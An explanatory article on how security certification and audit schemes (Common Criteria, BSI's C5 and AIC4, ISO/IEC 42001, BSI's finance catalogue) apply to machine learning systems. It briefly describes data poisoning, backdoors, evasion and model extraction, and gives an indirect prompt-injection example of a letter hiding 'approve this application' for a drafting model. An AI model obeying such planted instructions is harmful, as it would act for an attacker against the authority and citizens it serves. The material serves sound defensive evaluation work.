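# Security evaluation criteria for machine learning systems

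## What security certification checks, and what a trained model lacks

Security evaluation criteria are published requirements that an independent examiner uses to check how secure a computer product or service is. Governments and companies use the results when they buy things they cannot easily inspect themselves, such as smart cards, operating systems, firewalls and cloud services. Most of these criteria assume that engineers design a system piece by piece and can say in writing what each piece should do.

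To build a machine learning model, developers collect examples, such as labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match most of the labels. Nobody writes down what the model should do with each input. Several bodies have nonetheless tried to set security criteria for such systems. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published AIC4, a catalogue for cloud services that use machine learning, in 2021. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has studied how far existing standards and certification schemes can cover AI. Other specialists are working on the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating IT products. All of these efforts start from an approach to evaluation much older than modern machine learning.

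### How a product evaluation works

The International Organization for Standardization publishes the Common Criteria as ISO/IEC 15408. Agencies from twelve countries contributed to the current edition, Common Criteria (2022). Its general model starts with someone who has valuable data to protect. That person needs to know whether a product's security controls, if they work as described, are enough to counter the threats, and whether they do work as described. Many data owners lack the expertise to find out and would rather not take the developer's word for it, so they rely on an evaluation by someone else.

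The developer begins by naming the target of evaluation, the product or part of a product that the evaluator will examine. The developer then sets out its security claims in a document called a security target, which lists the threats, any security rules the product must enforce, and the assumptions about where the product will run. The developer uses these to derive security functional requirements, which state what the product must do. The standard provides template sentences with blanks for writing these requirements. One template requires the product to detect a certain number of failed login attempts. The developer fills in the number, such as 3, and completes a companion sentence that states what the product does next, such as locking the user out permanently.

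Buyers with similar needs can also write a protection profile, a reusable document that sets out the requirements for a type of product. Developers can then claim that their products conform to it.

A security target also contains security assurance requirements, which specify the evidence the developer must provide and the checks the evaluator must make. The evaluator, who usually works at an independent laboratory approved by a national authority, follows Common Criteria's companion manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). A central piece of evidence is the functional specification, which describes the interfaces to the product's security functions. It explains each interface's purpose, use, parameters, actions and error messages. The evaluator uses this specification and the functional requirements to work out how the product should respond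 to an input. The evaluator also maps each functional requirement to the interfaces that carry it out and judges whether the descriptions are complete and accurate. The developer must explain what a parameter means, for instance that an integer gives the number of users currently logged in, rather than just state its type.

The evaluator then reruns some of the developer's tests, adds new ones and looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The verdict is pass or fail. A pass means that the product has met all the assurance requirements, which gives a stated level of assurance that it meets the functional requirements. A certification body may then issue a certificate, but the standard itself does not cover that step.

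A pass applies only to a particular version of a product and depends on assumptions about its operating environment. Evaluators treat those assumptions as true and do not test them. The developer may not make such assumptions about the target of evaluation itself, because its behaviour is what is being evaluated. If the developer repairs a vulnerability discovered after the product is in use, the old result may no longer be valid. Keeping the assurance then requires a re-evaluation, for which the Common Criteria give no detailed procedure.

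### Certificates and attestation reports

People use "certification" for at least three different arrangements, and the differences matter for AI because not all existing criteria lead to a certificate.

In product certification, a laboratory tests a product and an authority certifies it. BSI certifies products against its own Technical Guidelines as well as the Common Criteria. According to BSI's *Areas to be audited*, independent private bodies that BSI has recognised usually carry out the technical work.

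Management-system certification examines an organisation. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 27001, requires an organisation to set up, maintain and keep improving a system for managing information security. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for ENISA, describes the limits of this for AI. Compliance is at the level of the organisation, while choosing the right security measures requires analysing the particular system. A well-run company can therefore still sell a fragile model. The certifying authority does at least see the evidence. In BSI's own version of the ISO 27001 scheme, for example, auditors send their reports to BSI for acceptance.

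An attestation report gives an auditor's opinion, which no authority has to approve. Auditors usually follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits or reviews of past financial statements. The FRC, the British audit regulator, which publishes a UK edition, defines an attestation engagement as one in which someone other than the auditor measures the subject against the criteria. Typically the provider's management describes its controls and states that they meet the criteria, and the auditor examines whether that is right. The auditor can give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, or limited assurance, which rests on less work.

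The security content of an ISAE 3000 attestation comes entirely from its criteria, which the standard defines as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter" (quoted by the accountants' institute ICAEW). An auditor may accept the engagement only if the intended readers will have access to these criteria. For cloud services in Germany, the criteria are usually C5, BSI's general catalogue of cloud security criteria. The audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025) describes an ISAE 3000 attestation as the way to demonstrate compliance with C5.

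C5 reports come in two types. According to the audit firm Schellman, a Type 1 examination covers the provider's description of its system and the design of its controls as of a specified date. A Type 2 examination also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period. Suppose a provider requires managers to review staff access rights every month. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the rule is suitable and in place on the specified date, and for a Type 2 report, the auditor also asks for records of the reviews from a sample of months.

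Both types are in current use. centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) is based on an audit report of 12 June 2026 about one of the German hosting company's cloud services. An older Type 2 example, AWS's *C5 Type 2 attestation report now available with 141 services in scope*, covers Amazon's cloud from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2021. A Type 2 report is much better evidence about daily practice, but it still covers only a period that has already ended.

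Neither a C5 report nor an AIC4 report is a certificate. The audit firm Coalfire writes that "there is no certifying body for C5." According to BSI's *C5 introduction*, the office neither helps select auditors nor checks their reports, and customers have to read the reports and draw their own conclusions. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* states that AIC4 has no certification procedure either. Reports and certificates are easily confused. For example, heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* uses the term "Type 2 certification" for the Type 2 report that the German digital healthcare system requires.

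### A login function and an image classifier

The login function from the Common Criteria example shows what a product evaluation needs. It receives a user name and a password, and counts each user's failed attempts. The correct response to every input fits into a few lines. If the count has reached 3, the function should refuse the login. Otherwise, if the password matches, it should let the user in and reset the count to zero. If the password does not match, it should refuse the login and add one to the count.

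Compare an image classifier that reads road signs for a car. The input is a photograph and the output is one of perhaps 40 types of sign. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, which is why the developer turned to machine learning in the first place. What the developer has is a set of photographs with labels, and an average. If the model gives photograph x the label f(x), and the right label is y, the error rate on a test set of n photographs is:

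error rate = (number of photographs for which f(x) ≠ y) / n

Suppose the model gets 300 out of 10,000 test photographs wrong, an error rate of 3%. If the test photographs are a random sample of those the car's camera will take, the true error rate is probably between about 2.7% and 3.3%. But we can't tell from this rate which photographs the model will get wrong.

An evaluator who treats this classifier like the login function runs into trouble early, when tracing the requirements. The evaluator can follow the login function's lockout rule from the security target to the login interface, and from there to the lines of code that keep the count. Where testing is impractical, the Common Criteria methodology accepts a code inspection instead, provided it shows that the product should behave as required. The classifier has source code too, but the code mostly describes multiplications and additions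 that would be much the same in a model for reading X-rays. The ability to recognise a stop sign lies in the parameters, possibly millions of them, and an evaluator generally cannot identify which ones fulfil a given requirement. Bezombes and colleagues likewise warn that the opacity of some models might hinder the usual quality assurance for software.

Test coverage is even harder. The methodology requires a test of every value for which the evaluator expects qualitatively distinct behaviour, but not of every possible value, even at its strictest level. A two-byte length field can take 65,536 values, but it is enough to test a few typical ones and special cases such as zero and the maximum, because there is good reason to think that the code treats the values in between alike. For the login function, the important cases are a correct password after two failures and a correct password after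 three.

The classifier may have only one interface, which a single test would exercise. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, can take more than 10^362,000 different values, and nobody has a list of groups of inputs that the model is sure to treat the same way. Two photographs that look identical to a person can receive different labels. Bezombes and colleagues identify the large input space and the sensitivity to small changes as features of machine learning that existing standards do not fully reflect.

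A single mistake found in testing is weaker evidence of a vulnerability in a trained model than in conventional software. The Common Criteria define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can use to violate the functional requirements. If a login function must lock users out after three failures, one case in which it doesn't is enough to prove a flaw. But if a classifier has a 3% error rate, one stop sign misread as a speed limit sign proves very little, because some such mistakes are expected. Bezombes and colleagues note that a machine learning system cannot reach 100% on both precision (the share of its detections that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it detects), so it will sometimes be wrong, and it is hard to know when. They suggest that users who know a system's normal precision and recall could treat values outside that range as a possible sign of an attack.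 They say this works better against large-scale attacks than specific ones; an attack that causes one particular stop sign to be misread would barely change either measure.

A developer could set a requirement on average error, such as "at most 3% errors on this test set", which is precise and which any laboratory could check, but it would not cover deliberate attacks. An attacker does not pick photographs at random, so a model can meet the requirement in full and still fail on every photograph that the attacker has prepared.

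Another option is to evaluate only the ordinary software around the model, such as access controls and the update mechanism. Evaluators know how to do this, and it is worth doing. But the model then becomes part of the operating environment, which evaluators assume works as intended. The Common Criteria allow a target that is only part of a product, provided nobody presents the result as an evaluation of the whole product. They also caution that applying the standard to inappropriate products "can result in meaningless evaluation results".

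Rule-based systems also make mistakes, and no laboratory tests an operating system exhaustively. But the evaluator of a conventional product, unlike the evaluator of a trained model, usually has a written statement of what the product should do and can judge a mistake against it.

### How models fail

Some failures of trained models come from attacks on the learning process or on what the model has learned. Others come about with no attacker at all. Five terms recur in the literature:

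- Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. For example, someone adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limits, and the finished model misreads any stop sign that carries such a sticker.
- An evasion attack alters an input, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. For example, someone changes a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign, and the model reports a speed limit although a person sees no difference.
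- Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers. For example, a competitor sends a paid service many thousands of images and trains a copy on the labels that come back.
- Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, a model trained on patients at a cancer clinic is unusually confident about one person's scan, which suggests that this person was a patient there.
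- Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right outputs, that alters a deployed model's performance. For example, a country introduces a new design of road sign, and a model that learned the old design starts to make more mistakes.

Bezombes and colleagues class poisoning and evasion as attacks on integrity, and extraction and membership inference as attacks on confidentiality. These categories are old in computer security, but the usual defences do not fully address these attacks. An attacker can often carry out evasion, extraction or membership inference by sending queries through the same interface as any customer, without breaking an access control. Poisoning does not require a break-in either, if the developer collects training data from public websites where the attacker can post. Drift can occur without any change to the product, so a rule that ties a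 certificate to a version would not catch it.

BSI believes auditors need reliable criteria, methods and tools before anyone can issue security certificates for AI. Its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2019, coordinates work on them. The criteria must let an evaluator determine whether the data was sound, whether the model withstands attack, and whether the result still holds later, when the inputs may have drifted or the provider may have retrained the model.

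## Auditing the provider and disclosing the findings: Germany's AIC4 catalogue

AIC4 was BSI's first set of such criteria. An auditor who applies it examines the provider's security measures and reports the findings. Each customer, rather than the auditor, then decides whether those measures are enough for its own purposes.

### Why BSI wrote the catalogue

Suppose a hospital rents a cloud service that turns doctors' dictation into text. The provider collected the training data, trained the model and runs it on its own computers, so the hospital sees only the resulting text. Both sides have to analyse their risks and protect themselves, but BSI observes that cloud customers usually lack the information to evaluate a provider's safeguards. *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer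 IAIS, similarly notes that a component from an outside supplier can strongly affect the quality of a company's whole AI system, though the company may learn very little about that component.

An independent auditor can look inside the provider's organisation and describe the safeguards in a report. The customer can then use the report in its own risk analysis.

C5 reports already disclosed audit findings on cloud services in general, but established security standards did not cover threats specific to AI. According to Mock and colleagues, BSI wrote AIC4 to close this gap, starting with AI services in the cloud, and published it in February 2021. The catalogue contains only AI-specific criteria and treats compliance with C5 as a prerequisite. BSI therefore says that a customer usually needs two reports, one under C5 on conventional IT security and one under AIC4 on the risks that machine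 learning adds.

Applying AIC4 is voluntary. BSI suggests considering it if a service uses machine learning intensively or in places that could affect information security, or if customers need to know how the provider uses machine learning before they can judge whether the service suits them.

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is intended for services that use standard machine learning methods and improve step by step with training data. These methods include boosting and random forests, which combine many simple models, typically decision trees, into a more accurate one. They also include deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable parameters. Typical applications are classifying images, dividing an image into regions, and processing text or speech.

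The AIC4 catalogue does not explicitly focus on federated learning or reinforcement learning. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data, so criteria about how a provider manages its data need changes to fit. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. BSI says that parts of the catalogue still apply to both, but need adaptations and extensions. This gap matters more now than in 2021, because developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train the chatbots and AI agents that cloud providers sell.

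An AIC4 audit gives no opinion on whether the provider handles personal data lawfully, but it covers some related security measures. For example, criterion DM-02 requires the provider to control who can access its data, and the provider's risk assessment must include attacks that extract data from a model.

### Seven areas, 39 criteria

The catalogue groups its criteria into seven areas. Mock and colleagues list 39 criteria in all, each with supplementary information on how a provider can meet it.

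- Security and robustness (7 criteria): the provider monitors threats such as manipulated training data, tests the learning process and the finished model with simulated attacks, and takes countermeasures.
- Performance and functionality (10 criteria): the provider sets performance goals that suit the application, follows recognised methods of training and validation, and deals with shortfalls. People must be able to change the service's decisions.
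- Reliability (6 criteria): the provider logs requests to the model, looks for irregularities, handles security incidents, and keeps backups of the data and the model.
- Data quality (6 criteria): the provider defines quality requirements for the data it uses in development and operation, including the labels, and checks the data against them.
- Data management (4 criteria): the provider controls access to data, records where the data came from and assesses how credible the sources are.
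- Explainability (2 criteria): the provider works out how far customers need explanations of the service's decisions, and tests the explanations it offers.
- Bias (4 criteria): the provider looks for bias that could harm the service's functioning or security, and reduces it where it is intolerable.

Nearly all of these describe what people in an organisation do, and none sets a target value for a model's accuracy or robustness. The catalogue is more specific about ordinary IT. For example, it requires the provider to test its recovery procedures at least once a year.

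### From OIS-06 to SR-02

Risk management shows how AIC4 builds on C5. Criterion OIS-06 in C5 requires a cloud provider to manage its risks systematically, which usually means keeping a list of things that could go wrong, rating each one and deciding what to do about it. Criterion SR-02 in AIC4 requires the provider to include attacks specific to AI in this existing process.

The road sign classifier from the previous section could be offered as a cloud service. Under OIS-06 alone, the provider's list of risks might contain stolen passwords, a fire in the data centre and a dishonest administrator. Under SR-02, the provider also has to consider attackers who slip mislabelled photographs into the training data or alter a photograph so that the classifier misreads it. For each attack, the provider describes how the attacker might proceed, then estimates how likely the attack is and how much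 damage it would do.

Under the other criteria in this area, the provider follows news of attacks and works them into threat scenarios. It repeats the risk assessment regularly and when new threats appear. It also attacks its own training process and model to see the effects, and introduces countermeasures such as a detector for unusual inputs.

Then the risk owner, the person at the provider who is responsible for a given risk, must formally accept both the countermeasures and the remaining risk. If the risk owner refuses, criterion SR-07 requires the provider to reduce the risk further. Security incidents during operation feed back into the process as new threat scenarios.

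An auditor can follow all of this in the provider's records, which include the list of threats, the test reports and the risk owner's signature. The auditor does not need to know how the classifier should respond to a particular photograph.

The provider's risk owner decides how much risk is acceptable, but BSI makes customers responsible for any risks that remain after they have read the report. Mock and colleagues note that AIC4 does not specify whether the effects of a risk are those on the provider or on other people. In their deliberately exaggerated example, a company that cares only about profit discovers that its AI system might discriminate against users. It calculates that compensation would cost less than fixing the system and sets aside a budget for claims, which counts as successful risk management by the company's own definition.

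The same could happen with a security risk. A provider whose contract limits its liability to one month's fees could rate a misread stop sign as a minor loss, although the driver of the car would consider it more serious.

### Auditing without a functional specification

AIC4 has no functional specification to work with, so the provider must write requirements that a trained model can meet, such as targets for average performance, and rules for when a model is good enough to release. The auditor then checks whether the provider has written and justified these requirements, and whether it follows them.

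The provider chooses a performance measure, such as the error rate, and a target, such as 3%, and must show that the target suits the application. During training, it must watch for overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, and for underfitting, where it has learned too little from them. It validates the model on a trusted set of reference examples, which the catalogue calls a "golden" dataset. Once the service is running, the provider monitors its performance and retrains or changes the model if necessary.

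Each of these steps leaves evidence that an auditor can inspect. BSI says audits similar to those under C5 are possible, which would include Type 1 and Type 2 reports. If the error rate rose to 5% in March, a Type 2 auditor could ask what the provider did about it.

BSI would have struggled to set numerical targets that fit every service. Mock and colleagues explain that the right measure and target depend on the application and the type of AI, and that results are hard to compare across classes of use. An error rate of 3% may be excellent for sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable for reading road signs.

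AIC4 requires the provider to analyse how performance varies across the input space, as well as on average. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 test photographs show night scenes. The classifier gets 100 of these wrong, along with 200 of the 9,800 daytime photographs. Its overall error rate is 300 / 10,000, or 3%, which meets the target, but the rate is about 2% by day and 50% at night. A customer who sees this breakdown may decide to use the service only in daylight.

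A provider can set itself a weak target and meet it. Suppose a second provider offers a similar classifier with a target of 15%, documents its reasons, runs its tests and stays within the limit. Both providers could receive favourable reports, although one service makes up to five times as many mistakes as the other. The auditor has some grounds to object, since performance goals have to suit the application. But a provider that sells general image recognition may not know what its customers will use it for, and then the auditor will not know either.

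BSI accepts that an audit report does not by itself show that a service's robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability or bias is appropriate for a particular application. Customers have to study the report and decide for themselves. BSI advises them to request both the AIC4 and C5 reports at the start and then regularly, for example every year. It also warns that a report's usefulness depends on how complete it is and on the auditor's qualifications and independence. On this view, a 15% target is acceptable as long as the report discloses it. The target may be adequate for someone sorting holiday photographs, and a carmaker that needs a better one can choose another service.

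This is a reasonable answer for a carmaker with its own security department, but less convincing for a small company. A Common Criteria evaluation would at least give that company a verdict on the product, whereas an AIC4 auditor gives an opinion on whether the provider meets the criteria. A dental practice that wants to know whether a dictation service is safe enough still has to interpret error rates and threat scenarios on its own.

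Weak targets are also possible under the Common Criteria, because developers write their own security targets. But buyers can respond by writing a protection profile and purchasing only products that conform to it. AIC4 has no equivalent, although a group of customers could create one. An association of hospitals, for example, could publish minimum targets for dictation services and ask providers to adopt them before the audit. This would fit Mock and colleagues' point that someone has to make AI requirements concrete for each class of uses before anyone can measure a system against them.

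### Explainability and bias

When BSI published AIC4, it described the catalogue as a baseline that independent auditors could reliably assess. BSI is more cautious in its FAQ, where it calls the extent to which explainability can be audited an open question, especially for neural networks, and says the same of robustness. These statements are compatible if the auditor assesses the provider's work on explainability without judging how good the explanations are, and the two explainability criteria are written with this in mind.

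EX-01 requires the provider to analyse how much explanation its service needs, given the context and how critical the application is. If the provider finds a need, it must take suitable measures. EX-02 covers testing the service's explainability.

A service might flag suspicious traffic on a company's network. If human analysts review all the traffic anyway and use the flags only to set the order of review, the provider may conclude that it need not explain them. If the service disconnects computers automatically, staff will want to know why a machine has gone offline, so the provider might list the features of the traffic that contributed most to each decision. The provider would also have to disclose the limits of such a list, which can show that the time of day influenced a decision but not that the decision was right.

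The provider also has to address trade-offs between explainability and performance. Mock and colleagues give the example of deep neural networks that recognise objects better but are harder to interpret. They also point out that disclosing all of a model's hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, can create new opportunities for attack.

BSI recognises that the provider's own decisions largely determine what these criteria require in practice, so it wants the audit report to document the need for explainability, the measures taken and their limitations. A provider can still decide that its service needs no explanations and do nothing more, but the customer can read the reasoning and disagree.

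The four bias criteria follow a similar pattern. The provider first considers whether bias could arise and what effects it might have. It then tests the data and the service for bias, mitigates any that is intolerable, and repeats the assessment regularly. It must tell users about the remaining threats and limitations.

AIC4 considers bias only where it affects information security. BSI explains that bias is often closely linked to moral or ethical questions, such as whether a system treats individuals or groups fairly, and that it has no mandate to comment on those. The exclusion does not mean that BSI considers other kinds of bias harmless.

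Suppose a company uses face recognition to let people log in. For most users, the system mistakes 1 in 10,000 strangers for the account holder. For users from one ethnic group, it makes this mistake with 1 in 500 strangers from the same group. Such a stranger is 20 times as likely to get into their accounts, so this bias is a security problem and falls under AIC4. Now suppose another service ranks job applicants and consistently places women too low. This may be serious discrimination, but it does not help an attacker, so an auditor may have nothing to report about it under AIC4.

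Customers concerned about discrimination therefore need information from elsewhere. One possible aid is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), published in 2020 by an expert group set up by the European Commission. Companies use its questions to assess their own AI systems on ethical, legal, environmental and technical matters. BSI regards AIC4 and ALTAI as complementary. An auditor cannot formally check a company against ALTAI, but a company that builds a cloud service into its own product can use the provider's AIC4 report to answer some of ALTAI's security questions.

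### The comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

In their study, Mock and colleagues mainly examined a different approach, the draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. It plays much the same role for AI that ISO/IEC 27001 plays for information security, and sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities, resources and internal audits. The researchers compared the draft topic by topic with AIC4, ALTAI and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

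They found AIC4 more concrete on technical matters and the draft more thorough on management.

| Topic | AIC4 | Draft of ISO/IEC 42001 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | Security incidents such as leaks, corrupted data, attacks and failures | Any "effect of uncertainty"; the draft also recommends assessing effects on individuals and society as part of risk management |
| Performance targets | The provider sets them | The organisation sets them |
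| Training and validation | Specific points, such as overfitting and the "golden" dataset | The organisation defines and documents its own methods |
| Malicious inputs | The provider must monitor requests to detect them | No requirement for a detection process |
| Likelihood of errors | Confidence levels and an analysis across parts of the input space | Not addressed |
| Responsibilities | Brief, such as the risk owner's formal acceptance | Detailed roles for security, privacy, human oversight and suppliers |

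The draft covered technical matters only in an annex of recommended controls. Mock and colleagues still judged its technical coverage sufficient, because it required organisations to set up processes that would address the technical requirements in the other documents. They expected a provider that conformed to the finished standard to find it easier to comply with AIC4. But they did not think a certified management system was enough to show that an AI system is trustworthy. Showing this would require developing more detailed technical requirements and assessment procedures.

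Microsoft sponsored the study and, as a large provider of cloud AI services, had an interest in both documents. Fraunhofer IAIS was also a member of the German committee that follows the ISO group's work on AI standards, which gave the researchers access to the draft. The researchers disclose both connections, and several of their findings are unfavourable to the draft. But the draft was not public, so most readers could not check the comparison. The researchers compared only the texts and did not investigate whether providers that follow AIC4 or the draft end up with more secure models. ISO published the finished standard in 2023, and its details may differ from those of the draft.

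### Uptake and current status

Nobody has a complete record of how many providers have undergone an AIC4 audit. Auditors do not notify BSI of their audits or send it their reports. As with C5, BSI does not certify anyone or select auditors, and it declines on principle to recommend any.

The audit firm PwC has carried out AIC4 audits of Deutsche Telekom and of Cognigy, which sells software for automating customer service. Other providers may well have been audited too, since a provider can give its report to customers on request without publishing it.

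Companies tend to promote AIC4 in stronger terms than BSI uses. Cognigy's *Explainable AI*, a customer guide to the catalogue, includes a chapter on the benefits of "AIC4-audited, trusted AI". BSI leaves customers to decide whether an audited service deserves trust. The audit firm KPMG presents AIC4 as a way for cloud providers to demonstrate security, robustness and governance in accordance with the EU AI Act.

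An AIC4 report can supply evidence for that purpose, but it cannot settle whether a provider complies with the Act, because the law also concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. AIC4 covers these only where they overlap with information security. The service that ranks women too low could have a flawless AIC4 report and still break the law. According to Mock and colleagues, the Commission's original proposal treated conformity with certain European standards and specifications as conformity with the law. AIC4 is a national catalogue and does not have that status.

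BSI has decided not to update AIC4 because, it says, international work on criteria and test methods for AI is still under way and changing quickly. It intends the catalogue as a contribution to that work and to future European certification schemes. In slides for an ENISA conference, BSI (2023) also said its work on audit criteria, methods and tools was aimed at norms and standards. BSI had planned to cover federated and reinforcement learning in a revision of AIC4, but without one they remain outside the catalogue's main focus.

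AIC4 relies on the 2020 edition of C5 for its general requirements, and BSI has since revised C5. Providers can probably still use AIC4 with the newer edition, since BSI says AIC4's criteria could in principle be combined with other comparable catalogues. But providers and their auditors will have to work out which of the newer C5 criteria provide the basis for an AIC4 criterion such as SR-02.

According to usd's *A5* (2026), a notice from a German security consultancy, BSI has published a draft framework for auditing AI systems of all kinds, and the draft uses the same audit model as AIC4, based on the C5 approach and ISAE 3000.

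## Newer lists of controls and tests for AI security

Banks, hospitals and public authorities that already use AI can't wait for the international work on criteria to finish. Several organisations, including BSI, have therefore published lists of security measures and tests that people can apply now, although there is no agreed full method yet for evaluating a trained model.

### The case for a minimum list

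Some useful measures do not require knowing how to evaluate a model. If a researcher discovers that someone has planted poisoned images on a public website, a developer who kept a dated list of the web pages it copied can quickly check whether its training data might include them, but without the list it may never find out. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, recommends keeping such a list for this reason.

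A shared list also makes suppliers easier to compare. A hospital that buys AI software from five companies can ask all five the same questions, and a company that sells in several countries can prepare one set of answers. ETSI encourages countries outside Europe to adopt its standard and has mapped the requirements to American and Singaporean guidance.

These lists do not usually guarantee that a system that meets every item is secure. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from two other European standards organisations, does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It also acknowledges that some security techniques are not yet mature enough for every type of AI system.

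A developer can carry out every measure on a minimum list and still produce a model that makes too many mistakes for its intended use or that a known attack easily defeats. This is more likely with some lists than with others.

### BSI's catalogue for banks and insurers

In October 2023, BSI invited bids for a 22-month project on AI in finance. Its contract notice, *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023), required the contractor to develop test criteria and methods, try them on suitable applications, look for testing tools and point out unsolved problems. Bidders had to show experience with both finance and attacks on AI systems.

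The result, BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), came out on 2 June 2025. BSI wrote it in English because it is aimed at banks and insurers throughout the EU, as an aid to applying the AI Act. The catalogue contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to a consultancy's summary, d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. Another consultancy describes the areas in iason's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025):

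- AI security and robustness: resistance to evasion, model theft and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), and behaviour in unusual cases.
- IT security: access controls, network protection and suppliers.
- Monitoring: tracking performance, noticing anomalies and responding to incidents.
- Performance: correct functioning, efficiency, reliability and avoiding overfitting.
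- Governance: organisational structures, staff skills, reviews of AI policy and legal questions.
- Human oversight: whether people can intervene, and whether this works.
- Fairness: bias, ethical considerations and accessibility.
- Transparency: explanations, documentation and telling users about the AI.
- Data quality and management: sources, integrity, consent and documentation.
- Development: technical documentation, reasons for choosing a model and controlled release.

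This range is wider than AIC4's because it includes conventional IT security and ethical considerations. In 2023, BSI still listed ethics among the aspects of AI that were not its concern. It probably included ethics here because it designed the catalogue to support the AI Act, which also protects fundamental rights.

According to d-fine, each criterion comes with requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to existing rules. The tester reads the bank's records for document-based tests and runs the system for technical ones. The evaluation starts with a questionnaire about the system and its risks, which helps the tester tailor the rest. A bank can do the evaluation itself or bring in an external auditor.

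### From a requirement to a test

Evasion shows how a requirement can lead to a technical test. Suppose a bank uses a model that gives every card payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and blocks payments that score above 0.8. An evaluation could go like this:

1. The requirement is that the system should still recognise fraud when a fraudster adapts a payment to avoid detection. The questionnaire shows that this matters here, because anyone with a stolen card can try payments and see which ones go through.
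2. The tester reads the bank's threat analysis to find out what a fraudster can change. This includes the amount, the time and the shop, but not the cardholder's payment history.
3. The tester takes 1,000 fraudulent payments that the model currently blocks. A program changes the amount, time and shop of each payment up to 20 times, and checks whether any version scores 0.8 or less.
4. The program succeeds with 120 of the payments. The tester records the result and compares it with the bank's own limit, if it has one.

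The attack success rate is:

attack success rate = payments that get through after changes / payments tested = 120 / 1,000 = 12%

This figure applies only to one attack. A program that makes 200 attempts per payment, or that uses a better search, might get far more than 120 payments through. The bank still has to decide whether 12% is acceptable.

### Who should set the thresholds

Nicole Trebel, a consultant at the German security firm usd, thinks BSI leaves too much of this work to companies. In usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), she recommends the finance catalogue and a related one for public administration as templates for internal guidelines. But she says the catalogues do not define specific methods, thresholds or testing processes, and that companies need a lot of expertise to apply them.

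Her criticism of the methods seems too strong for the finance catalogue, since BSI says it suggests test methods and tools. One of Trebel's colleagues even praises the way it combines auditing with technical testing. But a bank doesn't have to follow a suggestion, and it could choose an easier test than the one above. Her criticism of the missing thresholds is more serious. Two auditors could look at the same 12% and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could use the catalogue to show that the other was wrong. (usd sells audits and security tests, so it benefits if companies need outside help.)

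The case for leaving thresholds to the user is, as with AIC4, that the right target depends on the application. BSI argued in 2023 that practical criteria for security-critical AI have to treat it as part of a larger system with a particular use. For fraud, a rough calculation shows how much this matters:

expected monthly loss = attacks per month × success rate × average loss per successful attack

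Suppose a retail bank faces 100 such attacks a month and loses €50 each time one succeeds. At a success rate of 12%, it loses 100 × 0.12 × €50 = €600 a month. A corporate bank that faces the same number of attacks but loses €200,000 each time would lose €2.4 million. If its staff phone the customer before releasing any large transfer, and this stops 99% of the frauds that get past the model, the loss falls to €24,000 even though the model hasn't changed.

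A 5% limit for all banks would make the retail bank spend money to save €350 a month, and would allow a corporate bank that makes no phone calls to lose €1 million a month. This is a good argument against one threshold for the whole industry, but a weaker one against thresholds for narrower uses. A financial supervisor could set a limit for card fraud models at retail banks, and specify the attack and the number of attempts. But developers would then train their models against that attack, and the results would overstate how well the models resist others.

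A failing model can therefore get through an evaluation under the finance catalogue. A bank could measure 12%, declare it tolerable and write down its reasons. An external auditor might object, but would have to argue from the bank's circumstances rather than from a fixed limit. In August 2025, usd reported that audits of this type were already under way in the financial sector.

### Generative AI in public administration

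BSI's other sector catalogue, available only in German, is for German federal authorities that use generative AI. usd describes it as a non-binding guide that covers an AI system from development to decommissioning, with guidelines for risk analysis, documentation and regular review.

Suppose an authority uses a language model to draft replies to letters. Someone could hide an instruction in a letter, such as "approve this application", hoping the model will obey it. Hiding instructions in material the model will process is called indirect prompt injection. In a risk analysis, the authority would consider what harm such a letter could cause and what might prevent it. It might require an official to read every draft before it goes out.

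Because the guide is non-binding, an authority can use a model that follows most hidden instructions and still say it has complied with the guide, as long as it has analysed and documented the risk. How carefully the official reads the drafts largely determines whether citizens are harmed. According to usd, BSI describes meeting the criteria as only a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act.

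### Measurable goals and written arguments

Fraunhofer IAIS, the research institute that compared AIC4 with ISO/IEC 42001, has also published an assessment catalogue for trustworthy AI. The catalogue lets the developer set thresholds too, but the developer has to justify them and argue in writing that the system meets them.

The catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The developer first works out how much harm the system could do in each dimension. If the potential harm is low, the developer can explain why and stop there. Otherwise, the developer analyses the risks in more detail and sets objectives for them, with measurable criteria where possible.

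For example, the developer of a car's road-sign classifier rates the potential harm from unreliability as high, because misreading a sign could kill someone. Snow and dirt are among the risks, so the developer might set the objective that the classifier should misread a stop sign less than 1% of the time when snow or dirt covers up to 10% of it.

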